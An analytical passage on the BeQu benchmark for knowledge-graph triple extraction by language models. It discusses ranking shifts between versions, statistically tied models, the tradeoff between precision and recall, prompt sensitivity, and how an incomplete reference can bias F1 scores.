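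The ranking also changed between versions of BeQu. On the leaderboard that Giordano and Razniewski published in May 2026, F1 ranged from 0.171 to 0.473, with Claude Opus 4.6 in first place. In October, Claude was fifth at 0.345, a drop of 13 points, while GPT-5.4 dropped only 4. The judge had changed from Llama 4 Scout to Gemma 4, and the sample had grown from 200 subjects to 500, so either change could be responsible.

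Many neighbouring models in the October ranking are nearly tied. A t-test on the published averages and standard deviations finds a significant difference at the 5% level in only 6 of the 19 neighbouring pairs. It finds none among the top three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

The two Gemini models have the same F1, 0.370, but produced very different graphs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 13 triples per subject, with a precision of 71% and a recall of 25%. Gemini 3 Flash gave about 45, with a precision of 39% and a recall of 35%, the highest recall in the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be the better choice for reliable facts, though someone who wanted broad coverage and could check the facts might prefer Gemini 3 Flash.

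Producing more triples did not reliably raise F1. Qwen 3.5 27B produced the most, about 60 per subject, but its F1 was only 0.220. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between the number of triples and F1 is about 0.19, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. However, the four models that averaged fewer than ten triples per subject all did badly, with F1 below 0.24.

Changing the instructions for writing triples can shift a model's score by more than the gap between neighbouring models. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.340 with the standard prompt. When the prompt required relations from a fixed list based on Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for web data, precision rose from 55% to 77%, but recall fell from 25% to 12% and F1 fell to 0.203. The F1 of 0.340 is almost four standard deviations below the model's score in the main ranking, so some setting other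 than the prompt probably differed between that experiment and the ranking.

BeQu's reference covers only part of what is on the web about each subject. Giordano and Razniewski measured this for 100 subjects by increasing the number of web documents from 20 to as many as 200. On average, the original 20 documents contained 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of that in 200. A true statement can therefore fail the precision check because the reference texts do not mention it, and a recall of 35% means 35% of the reference, not of everything known about the subject.

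They argue that the ranking remains robust because every model faces the same reference. That holds only if gaps in the reference affect all models about equally. Suppose the web documents 100 facts about a bridge, the reference contains 41 of them, and two models each state 30 true facts. The first model mentions mostly well-known facts, and 25 of them are in the reference. The second mentions more obscure facts, and only 12 of them are in the reference. The first gets an F1 of 0.70 and the second 0.34 for the same number of true facts. Ranking the models again on the 100 subjects with larger references would show whether this happens in practice.
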